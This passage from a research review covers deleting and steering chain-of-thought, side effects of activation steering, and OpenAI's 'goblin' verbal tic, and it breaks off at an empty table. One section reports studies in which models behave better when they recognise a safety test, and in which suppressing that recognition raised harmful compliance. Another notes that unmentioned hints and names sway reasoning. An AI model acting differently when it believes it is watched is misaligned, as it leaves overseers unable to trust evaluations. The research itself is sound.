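The order of deletion made little difference. Ranking the steps by their influence inside the model left the 18% to 31%. Deleting them in random order left 22% to 33%, and in one of the ten comparisons it left fewer steps than the ranking did. A ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text, left 31% to 43% and did worse than random order every time. Random order had an advantage because it could try every step, while the other two methods first narrowed down the candidates. Even so, reading a chain seems to be a poor way to find out which steps the answer depends on.

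Nikankin and colleagues made the model answer immediately after the shortened chain, so it could not write the missing steps again. Their experiment shows which text the model needs in its context. In normal use, a model can also restate deleted steps, which makes a line of thought even harder to remove by deleting sentences.

### Suppressing second thoughts

A developer can steer the model away from a whole style of reasoning while it writes, instead of deleting sentences afterwards. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) targeted what they call non-linear steps, in which a model checks its work, backtracks or tries another approach, and identified them by words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

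Their method, CREST, works on the model's attention heads. It finds the heads whose activations best distinguish non-linear steps from ordinary ones, and computes each head's average activation v over the non-linear steps. After each paragraph of reasoning, it removes the part of the current activation x that points along v, then restores the original length:

x′ = (‖x‖ / ‖x − (x·v)v‖) · (x − (x·v)v)

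where v has length one. Restoring the length means that nobody has to choose a steering strength.

In an example that used plain subtraction instead of this formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved a problem in 17 steps. Suppressing non-linear reasoning reduced this to 12 steps and strengthening it increased it to 45, with a correct answer each time. Making the same change to the heads that were worst at distinguishing the two kinds of step barely changed the number of steps, so the effect depends on which heads are changed.

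### Shortening under a KL limit

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) steered a model towards shorter reasoning in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*. They collected 50 problems, each with a long solution by the model itself and a terse one by GPT-4o. Their steering vector was the average difference between the activations at the end of the terse and the long solutions. They added it at every token, at a strength γ chosen to keep the KL divergence between the original and steered next-token probabilities below ε = 0.001.

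If the logits respond to steering in a straight line, the largest permitted strength is

γ = 2√ε / a

where a measures how far the logits move per unit of steering. The full formula lowers γ further to allow for curvature. With ε at 0.001, the odds between any two possible next tokens change by less than 10%.

Such a small change can halve the length of a solution because the limit applies to each token separately. Over a chain of 4,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to about 4, which is enough to make the whole text very different.

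The limit is also less strict in practice than in the derivation. Azizi and colleagues estimate a from the median of their 50 examples, so the logits may move further at many other positions. The derivation covers only a change to the current token's activations, but the method also changes the activations of earlier tokens, which later layers read. Still, the chosen strength seems sensible, because accuracy began to fall close to that value when Azizi and colleagues increased γ step by step.

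The table gives results for both methods. The models whose names begin with R1 are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. MATH-500, AMC23, AIME 2025 and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Method | Model | Test | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | R1-Qwen, 1.5 billion | AMC23 | 72.5% → 90.0% | 8,951 → 5,584 |
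| CREST | R1-Qwen, 7 billion | MATH-500 | 91.6% → 92.4% | 4,020 → 2,661 |
| CREST | R1-Qwen, 7 billion | AIME 2025 | 43.3% → 43.3% | 12,139 → 8,083 |
| CREST | Qwen3, 30 billion | LiveCodeBench | 66.5% → 73.1% | 15,307 → 15,317 |
| Brevity vector | R1-Qwen, 7 billion | MATH-500 | 88.8% → 89.0% | 3,984 → 1,543 |
| Brevity vector | R1-Llama, 8 billion | GSM8K | 89.1% → 89.3% | 2,610 → 850 |
| Brevity vector | QwQ, 32 billion | MATH-500 | 93.8% → 94.2% | 4,508 → 2,222 |

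Accuracy held up in all of these tests, usually with much shorter reasoning, which fits the finding that most steps are dispensable. The large gains in accuracy are less certain. On AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues report that the smallest model's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 30.0% in one comparison but only from 17.0% to 20.3% in another. Its reasoning became much shorter in both.

Simpler interventions achieved much of the same reduction in tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested a penalty on the logits of words like "Wait". Under this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model used 3,173 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 92.4%, the same as with CREST, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 33.3%. In the comparison by Azizi and colleagues, instructing the same model to keep each step to a few words reduced its output to 1,852 tokens on MATH-500, with an accuracy of 88.2%.

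Neither study measured what replaced the missing steps. The steady accuracy suggests that the probability went mostly to continuing the solution or finishing it. But average accuracy could stay steady even if the model did worse on problems where its first attempt is wrong and reconsidering would have caught the mistake. Measuring accuracy separately on problems that the original model solved only after backtracking would show whether this happened.

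### Reasoning after an instruction not to reason

A developer may want to remove written reasoning altogether to save time and money. Many models have a switch that turns off the separate section where they normally reason. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this stops the reasoning, using six models and three kinds of question. GPT-5.5 judged whether the visible text contained at least one explicit step of inference. Human annotators agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

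They compared the switch alone with the switch plus an instruction to "give the final answer directly without any reasoning". The table shows the share of responses that still contained explicit reasoning.

| Type of question | Reasoning switched off | Switched off, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

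On open-ended questions, the switch mostly moved the reasoning from its own section into the answer. The switch alone doesn't tell the model to leave out its working, so this result shows less disobedience than the paper's subtitle, *LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To*, suggests. The 62% is more striking because those responses came after a plain instruction to leave it out.

Where the instruction did work on open-ended questions, it raised the share of responses containing only an answer from nearly zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy on the other two question types changed much less. Those questions have few possible answers, so a model can often pick the right one without writing out any reasoning.

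Differences between the questions could explain this pattern, so Lei and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, on the same questions rewritten in three forms. With reasoning switched off, 37% of its responses contained explicit reasoning when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, compared with 87% for multiple-choice versions and 90% for open-ended ones. The form of the question therefore affects how often this model reasons explicitly, even when the problem is the same.

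In a harsher test, they began each model's response with "The answer is" and an opening bracket. The models still wrote some reasoning, either inside the bracket or after a first answer that they later corrected. Average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33% across the four models tested this way. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, which counted the first answer even if the model corrected it.

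These experiments measure only visible text. A response that shows no steps may still depend on intermediate calculations in the model's layers, and Lei and colleagues make no claim about those.

### The thought "this is a test"

If a model recognises that it is being tested for safety, it may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers have therefore tried to suppress this recognition to see whether the behaviour changes.

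Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair differed only in details such as a web address, which looked real in one and obviously made up in the other. Another model marked the passages where the reasoning model suspected a test, for example "Perhaps the user is testing my compliance with such requests".

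They trained a linear classifier on the activations from marked and unmarked passages, and its weights give a direction for test awareness. They found the 800 rows of the model's weight matrices most closely aligned with this direction and subtracted a multiple of the direction from each row. The table shows how often the reasoning mentioned two related thoughts before and after this change. They drew 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a separate collection.

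| Model | "I am being tested", paired requests | "I am being tested", HarmBench | "This scenario isn't real", paired requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 17.7% → 0.8% | 22.9% → 0% | 32.0% → 7.3% |
| Qwen3 | 22.9% → 6.2% | 13.0% → 0% | 31.0% → 23.1% |
| Distill-Qwen | 11.7% → 0.9% | 7.1% → 0% | 21.5% → 10.0% |

Suppressing the thought that the user is testing the model worked well. The closely related thought that the setting is fictional was harder to remove, especially in Qwen3, which still mentioned it in almost a quarter of its responses. A model that no longer writes that the user is testing it may still write that the website is fake, and could infer the test from that.

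Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models carried out harmful tasks on the paired requests and HarmBench. On short tasks that required tools, the effect depended on the model and on whether the details looked real. With realistic details, suppressing test awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks. Increasing test awareness raised compliance with harmful requests in obviously hypothetical settings, presumably because the model treated them as harmless exercises.

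A doubling suggests that ordinary tests underestimate how often Qwen3 would comply with real users. But editing hundreds of weight rows could also weaken refusals directly, without changing whether the model thinks it is being tested. Models trained to behave differently in tests allow a better check, because researchers know in advance how these models should behave when they think a situation is real. A group from the MATS research programme trained several such models. Steering made them show their deployment behaviour on prompts that normally trigger their test behaviour, and vice versa. This shows that steering can act on the distinction between tests and real use in models trained to make it, but a commercial model may represent that distinction differently.

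Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the idea to a model shortly before its release. The researchers inhibited internal representations of evaluation awareness both in scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave and in longer conversations with an automated auditor. They built some of the steering vectors by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. Steering made Claude mention tests less often and, in some cases, give misaligned responses more often. At least some of the model's good behaviour in those scenarios therefore seems to have depended on representations related to being tested.

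The company repeated the exercise a few months later with Claude Opus 4.5, after removing some training material that had encouraged the model to reason about tests. Steering again reduced mentions of tests, but this time it had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Perhaps the newer model's good behaviour depended less on recognising a test, or perhaps steering stopped the model from mentioning tests but not from recognising them.

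### When a thought leaves no trace in the text

A low rate of mentions doesn't show whether a model has stopped recognising tests or has only stopped mentioning them. Abdelnabi and Salem's method makes the second possibility quite plausible. They took their direction from passages in which the model wrote about being tested, and from one of the last layers, where the activations are close to determining the next word, so the direction may mainly control whether the model mentions being tested. In the instruction experiments, forbidden concepts also remained detectable in the activations when the answers didn't name them, though the prompt had supplied those concepts.

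Macar and colleagues offer more direct evidence that something a model leaves out of its written reasoning can still affect its answer. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that option at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they found a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

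They then moved the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The influence was spread across multiple sentences, so deleting one wouldn't have removed it.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it appears because Macar and colleagues chose chains that ended in the hinted answer. Any chain that ends in option B will tend to make B more likely as more of it is included, with or without a hint. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would have been a useful comparison. Across all their chains, not just the selected ones, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider.

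They found a similar influence in hiring decisions, where models' explanations almost never refer to ethnicity or gender. When Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters evaluated the same CVs under different names, the names changed which other points came up in its reasoning, such as whether the candidate was overqualified. Averaged over eight CVs, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the gap between candidates with typically Black female and typically White male names, although the relationship was significant for only five of the eight. Deleting every sentence about ethnicity or gender would have changed almost nothing, because there were hardly any.

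## Tests for side effects on unrelated output

Most of the experiments so far used prompts on which the unwanted continuation was likely. A developer who suppresses outdoor plans also needs to check for three kinds of side effect on other output. The model may get worse in general, for example by writing a clumsy soup recipe or getting its quantities wrong. It may also change a related behaviour that the developer wanted to keep, such as giving directions to a park when asked. Other changes appear only under unusual prompts, such as one containing a misleading document that the user pasted in, so ordinary tests will not reveal them.

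Researchers have mostly tested for general damage. Goyal and Daumé (2026) reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. Eight included a check of fluency or performance on standard tests, two included at least a partial check of related behaviour, and none included a check of whether that behaviour was preserved under unusual prompts.

### Who bears the general damage

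A test for general damage can miss damage confined to a small part of the text. In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues found that several methods for making language models less toxic raised perplexity more on African American English than on English associated with white speakers. The methods also made the models worse at predicting text that mentioned minority groups. The researchers traced the problem to the data used in these methods, in which harmless text that was in African American English or mentioned minority groups was too often labeled "toxic".

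The models in that study are long obsolete, so its figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the same cause could affect any method that uses labelled examples to learn what to remove, and an average would hide the effect. Suppose 5% of the test text is in a minority dialect, and an intervention raises perplexity by 40% on that part and does not change it on the rest. Perplexity on the whole text rises by only 1.7%. The wedding vector's nearly unchanged perplexity on unrelated sentences was also an average, so it could hide a similar effect.

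### Control and quality in steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured general damage from steering on a practical task, summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each steering vector came from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability. They tried steering strengths from −5 to 5 and compared the vectors with instructions that asked for the same property.

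The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries written by the smallest Llama model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without intervention, the average was −0.08.

| Intervention | Towards negative | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Vector, strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Vector, strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

The vector could change the output more than the instruction could, but steering strengths above 2 substantially lowered the quality of the summaries in every model, whereas instructions barely affected it. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then repeated words associated with the vector. They invented facts more often when the vector targeted sentiment than when it targeted readability. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

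The stage at which the model invents facts is more worrying, because the text still reads well. Braun and colleagues scored faithfulness by how closely each summary matched a human-written one in wording and meaning. One false event in a three-sentence summary may barely change this score, and they acknowledge that automatic scoring can miss subtle inventions.

Combining a vector with an instruction gave the best balance between changing sentiment and preserving quality, though it still harmed quality at high strengths. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, a vector at strength 0.5 with a matching instruction moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same.

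The study provides less evidence about removal. Subtracting the toxicity vector had no measurable effect because the summaries contained almost no toxicity to begin with. Subtracting a topic vector did lower the topic score, from 0.14 to 0.02 in the smallest Llama model at a strength of −2, but that score doesn't measure what the summaries discussed instead.

Most vectors did not change the other measured properties. The exception was the toxicity vector, which also made the summaries more negative in tone. The sentiment vector had no comparable effect on toxicity, so side effects are not necessarily symmetric.

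### Related behaviour and misleading documents

Goyal and Daumé tested all three kinds of side effect together, which they call failures of general, control and robust specificity. They used five methods of making steering vectors on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each for two purposes.

The first purpose was to reduce overrefusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it sounds dangerous. A simple average-difference vector raised compliance with harmless requests from 68% to 100% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 84% to 92% in one with 8 billion. General abilities mostly held up, but a vector trained directly to make good answers more likely cut a Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62% to 33%. Refusal of plainly harmful requests fell significantly in only four of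 the twenty combinations of model and method, by 7 to 10 percentage points. But under adversarial prompts, refusals weakened in all four models, so steering for a harmless purpose can make a model less safe without ordinary tests showing it.

The other purpose was to make models rely on a document when it contradicts what they learned in training, which is useful if the document is newer. For example, when asked who won the 1994 American college basketball championship, the model would answer Arkansas from its training, but it should answer Duke when given a document altered to list Duke as the winner. The related behaviour to preserve is answering from training when there is no document. For the unusual prompt, Goyal and Daumé supplied a distractor, a document on the same subject that doesn't answer the question, such as a sentence about Kentucky winning in 1996. The correct answer is then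 Arkansas.

The table gives the share of desired answers before and after steering with the average-difference vector.

| Model | Altered document | No document | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

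With the vector, three of the four models almost never gave the right answer when there was a distractor, though the first two columns of results alone would have suggested that the vector was precise. The other four methods also lost accuracy with a distractor in every model.

The training examples may explain the failure. They included altered documents that the model should believe and questions without a document, but no documents that it should ignore. A vector that means "answer from whatever document is there" would fit all of them. The failure would then come more from too broad a target than from side effects, as when a token ban blocks every word with the same opening. Training on some distractors might help with similar ones, though Goyal and Daumé warn that, for refusals, tuning on known attacks may not protect against new ones.

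The scores count exact matches with the right answer, so they don't show what the models produced instead. Goyal and Daumé conclude that the models used the irrelevant information. That is likely, but accuracy could have fallen by the same amount if the models had declined to answer.

### Which behaviours move together

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, cast a wider net. Their 17 test sets cover seven areas:

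- harmfulness, meaning compliance with harmful requests
- bias, both in stereotyped answers and in agreement with openly toxic statements
- hallucination, including contradictions of a supplied text and unsupported claims
- social behaviours, such as flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human traits and prolonging a conversation
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which includes avoiding common misconceptions
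- normative judgment, made up of moral dilemmas and political opinions

Researchers used five established methods to steer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, aiming to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and then looked for changes in the models' other behavior. Some methods added a vector to the activations, and others removed the activations' component along a vector.

Steering changed social behaviours and normative judgment the most, whatever its aim. It hardly changed reasoning, so the tests of knowledge and mathematics that many researchers rely on to show that steering is harmless may miss these side effects. The table lists some of the changes that occurred together.

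| Aim of the steering | What else changed |
|---|---|
| More harmful compliance | More flattery and more attempts to prolong the conversation |
| Less hallucination | Political answers moved left in Gemma and right in Llama |
| Less bias | Hallucination rates shifted unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen |

The changes also depended on the method. Of two vectors meant to reduce unsupported claims in Llama, one made contradictions of a supplied text rarer and the other made them more common. The side effects of "steering against hallucination" depend on the vector and the model, so a developer can't look them up for the technique in general.

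Siu and colleagues sum up the side effects in an entanglement score. It is the square root of the average squared change over all test sets outside the target area:

E = √( (1/n) Σ (change in test set d)² )

With 16 such test sets, a score of 10 could mean that every one changed by 10 percentage points, or that one changed by 40 and the others didn't change. Squaring also discards the direction of each change, so a model that flatters less gets the same score as one that flatters more. This is reasonable for political opinions, where neither direction is better, but elsewhere the score doesn't distinguish improvement from harm. A plain average would keep the direction, but a gain of 20 points on one test set would cancel a loss of 20 on another.

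The ratio of improvement to entanglement also needs care. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio must mean that the target got worse. Siu and colleagues instead take it to mean that entanglement grew more than the target improved. For hallucination in Gemma, the ratio was negative for four of the five methods, so those vectors had side effects and made the target worse.

Two safeguards reduced the side effects. The standard procedure discards vectors that change next-token probabilities too much on a set of ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. A second procedure, conditional steering, applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target. It often kept the effect on the target with fewer side effects, but it worked poorly for bias, probably because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary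 instructions. Even with conditional steering, a vector meant to stop Llama from contradicting supplied texts also made it agree with toxic statements far more often.

### Predicting side effects from unsteered runs

Nobody can test every behaviour after every change, so it would help to know beforehand which ones to test. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects on a large scale and then tried to predict them.

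They listed 67 behaviours, from showing empathy to giving examples, and made a steering vector for each. In two Gemma 3 models, 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for, and in a Qwen 2.5 model 47 did. They applied each working vector at five strengths, positive and negative, to 96 prompts. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of a straight line through the scores shows how strongly one vector affects one behaviour.

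Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each vector. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. Some were much larger. In the smaller Gemma model, a vector for minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points. A random direction changed scores by less than 0.01 points, but this test was very small. In the experiments on cognitive bias, by contrast, arbitrary vectors had nearly as much effect as learned ones.

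About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, from elaborate answers to terse ones. Many side effects that look separate are therefore versions of the same change. For example, steering a model towards explaining a policy clearly is likely to make it take more initiative and teach more as well.

Cosine similarity predicted side effects poorly, although researchers have often used it to judge their risk, assuming that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while the effect of steering towards A on B often differs from the effect of steering towards B on A. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made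 it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

The exponential rule for steering doesn't predict this asymmetry. Under that rule, adding a little of vector A changes the average alignment with vector B at a rate equal to the covariance of the two alignments, so adding a little of B changes the average alignment with A at the same rate. The asymmetry must come from something the rule leaves out. Layers after the one where the vector is added may transform it, or the direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the one that identifies it.

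Ong and colleagues allow for both possibilities, using only ordinary answers from the unsteered model:

1. They record the activations at the layer where the vector will go in, and again four or five layers later.
2. They fit a linear map W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
3. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activations.
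4. They predict the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j as the dot product of rⱼ and Wvᵢ.

This takes 1,300 to 2,000 answers per model, while measuring the side effects directly takes about 128,000. The table shows how well several methods ranked a vector's side effects without any measurements of that vector. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
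|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copy from the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity but is far from perfect. Copying the side effects of a similar vector works better, though someone has to measure them first.

The forecast is more useful for predicting the direction of a side effect than its size. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. For size, it did worse than a simple rule that behaviours that usually react strongly to steering will do so again. That rule also needs earlier measurements. It would be sensible to use the forecast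 to choose which behaviours to test, but not to replace the tests.

These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. They also depend on the judge. A second model agreed closely with the judge, but the judge's agreement with ratings by one of the researchers met the target for only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

A straight-line fit across positive and negative strengths is also limited as a guide to removing a behaviour, because it assumes that subtracting a vector has an equal and opposite effect to adding it. On that assumption, if a vector for initiative adds examples, subtracting it should take the same number away. Ong and colleagues found statistically detectable curvature for 12% to 23% of the prompts they checked, compared with 5% expected by chance. The curvature was slight, but they tested only strengths at which the text stayed coherent,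 and strong suppression may well go beyond that range.

### Strength that varies by token

If most side effects come from steering text that didn't need it, the obvious remedy is to steer less of the text. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, added a gate to each steered layer. The gate is a small classifier, trained on 32 unwanted sentences and 32 neutral ones, that gives every token a number h between 0 and 1. The new activation is

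(1 − h) · (original activation) + h · (steered activation)

so a token that looks harmless stays almost as it was. The gate works with any steering method. The table shows toxicity scores for two of them, an average-difference vector and LinEAS, which learns a separate shift and scaling for each activation.

| Model | No steering | Vector | Vector with gate | LinEAS | LinEAS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
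| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

For each entry, the researchers chose the steering strength that lowered toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by no more than 5% and lowering the MMLU score by no more than 3%. The table therefore compares toxicity reductions under the same limits on general damage. The gate allows stronger steering within those limits.

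Both limits rely on encyclopedia text and exam questions, which contain little dialect. If the gate mistook harmless text in a dialect for toxic text, it would apply the vector at full strength to that text but barely at all to Wikipedia, so the method would still pass the test. A fair check would measure perplexity separately on harmless text from different groups of speakers.

A small demonstration also shows where the freed probability can go. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals such as "I can't assist with that", then gave it the opening of a story about a monkey that loves eating bananas. With the gate, the bananas disappeared under all three steering methods, but none of the continuations was a refusal. One turned to cheese and another to apples, pears and oranges, close substitutes like the blue bus. In the third, the monkey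 "lives in the file", and the text went on about file names.

Given an unrelated story about an old man in a forest, two of the three methods drifted into computer code without the gate, and the third drifted into an ancient Chinese text. With the gate, all three continued the story, even at twice the strength. These are single examples, but they suggest that a gate can protect unrelated prompts even if the replacement doesn't make sense on the prompts where it is applied.

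### Vectors that act only on the prompt

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) limited steering to the activations of four prompt tokens, the first two and the last two. An ordinary steering vector acts on every token, including each one the model writes. Their method makes no further changes while the model writes its answer, though the model still draws on the altered activations. Training sets the vector's strength as well as its direction, so the strength doesn't have to be tuned for each concept afterwards.

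On AxBench, the prompt-only vectors promoted concepts slightly better than the method by Wu and colleagues, scoring 0.80 against 0.76 out of 2 for the smallest model and 1.10 against 0.95 for the largest. The methods differed much more in their side effects. The table shows accuracy on a short version of the mathematics test GSM8K while each method was promoting an unrelated concept.

| Model | Unmodified | Instruction | Vector on every token | Vector on four prompt tokens |
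|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 79% | 61% | 6% | 50% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 93% | 89% | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 97% | 93% | 7% | 79% |

The ordinary vectors almost destroyed the models' ability to solve the problems, but this barely showed in AxBench's three scores because none of them measures whether an answer is correct. The prompt-only vectors avoided most of this damage but still lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 percentage points, more than a plain instruction did. Part of the drop comes from the task itself, since the model has to bring the Golden Gate Bridge into its arithmetic while also solving the problem.

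Acting on only four tokens also has drawbacks. On the mathematics prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, the prompt-only vectors steered the two Gemma models less effectively than ordinary vectors did, though they worked better on the larger Qwen model. Ordinary vectors at full strength were also harder to override with a user instruction to avoid the concept. Bao and colleagues tested only promoting concepts in these experiments. Suppressing them may be harder for a prompt-only vector, because an unwanted idea can first appear hundreds of tokens into the answer, where the vector no longer acts.

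## Observations of systems in public use

Side effects also appear in released models. These cases show that a problem occurs outside the laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence about its cause, because companies change many things between versions and outsiders rarely see the training. For example, OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to a particular training signal. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive places or groups, but could only guess why.

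### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first clearly noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the words' original frequency, and it didn't find the rise alarming at the time.

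Mentions of goblins rose more with GPT-5.4, and most of them came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style, rewarding answers that fitted it. The company compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward was higher for answers with those words. This is direct evidence that the reward favoured the words, though the figure doesn't show by how much.

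The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of "goblin" rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate went from 2% to 8% with the prompt, it would go from about 0.05% to 0.2% without it. Training that raised the logit of "goblin" by the same amount after every prompt would have roughly this effect.

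OpenAI says a tic can also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, so a tic that the reward has made common gets into the examples, and the next model learns it by imitation. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

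The habit may have spread less evenly in public use than during training. Learn AI Repeat's newsletter article *ChatGPT Goblins* reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 it rose 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, and fell for the businesslike ones. The article gives no source for these figures, so they are weak evidence. If they are right, the habit spread most to the styles most like Nerdy, which would fit Ren's account of how training on one prompt affects others.

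OpenAI's explanation is fairly convincing because the company could inspect the reward, the training samples and the public traffic. But it is the company's own account, and it doesn't include the most direct test, which would be to retrain the model without the reward and count how often it mentions goblins.

### Four remedies

OpenAI intervened in four ways, which the table compares.

| Remedy | What it changes | Published effect |
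|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompt | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward for creature words | Training of later models | None |
| Filtering creature words out of the training data | Training of later models | None |
| An instruction in Codex | The prompt | None |

Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 should have cut mentions of goblins by about two thirds, if its users moved to other personalities and then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else. But it did not remove the tendency to mention them in other output. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

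Changing the reward and the data addresses the cause, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found that cause. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any later measurement. Even if newer models no longer mention goblins, a simple comparison with older models couldn't show which change worked, because OpenAI made both together. Filtering out whole answers could also make playful answers rarer, as the conditional target would, and a filter based only on the word "goblin" would remove fairy tales too.

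Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes an instruction to GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, that appears twice in the same file: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The phrase "other animals or creatures" matters because a model that could no longer mention goblins might otherwise have mentioned gnomes instead.

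In laboratory tests, plain instructions suppressed concepts better than steering vectors did, so OpenAI's instruction to avoid mentioning goblins and other creatures may well work. But OpenAI gives no figures for it and doesn't say what the model writes instead. One user's chat logs gave a Gizmodo journalist the impression that GPT-5.5 was using "goblin" where a person might say "thingy". If so, a plain word like "thing" or "bug" would be the natural replacement, and most users would be happy with it.

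### What outsiders measured

The website Arena, where people compare answers from anonymous models, confirmed that GPT-5.5 used these words more than earlier models. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* quotes Arena as saying it had given the model no instruction against them. The rise was especially noticeable when the model wasn't set to think at length, according to Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), a repost of a news article.

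*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a small test posted on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to measuring the effect of the instruction. It put several questions to five GPT models, ten times each, with no system prompt and then with the whole Codex prompt. One question asked for the model's favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n".

| Model | No system prompt | Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|
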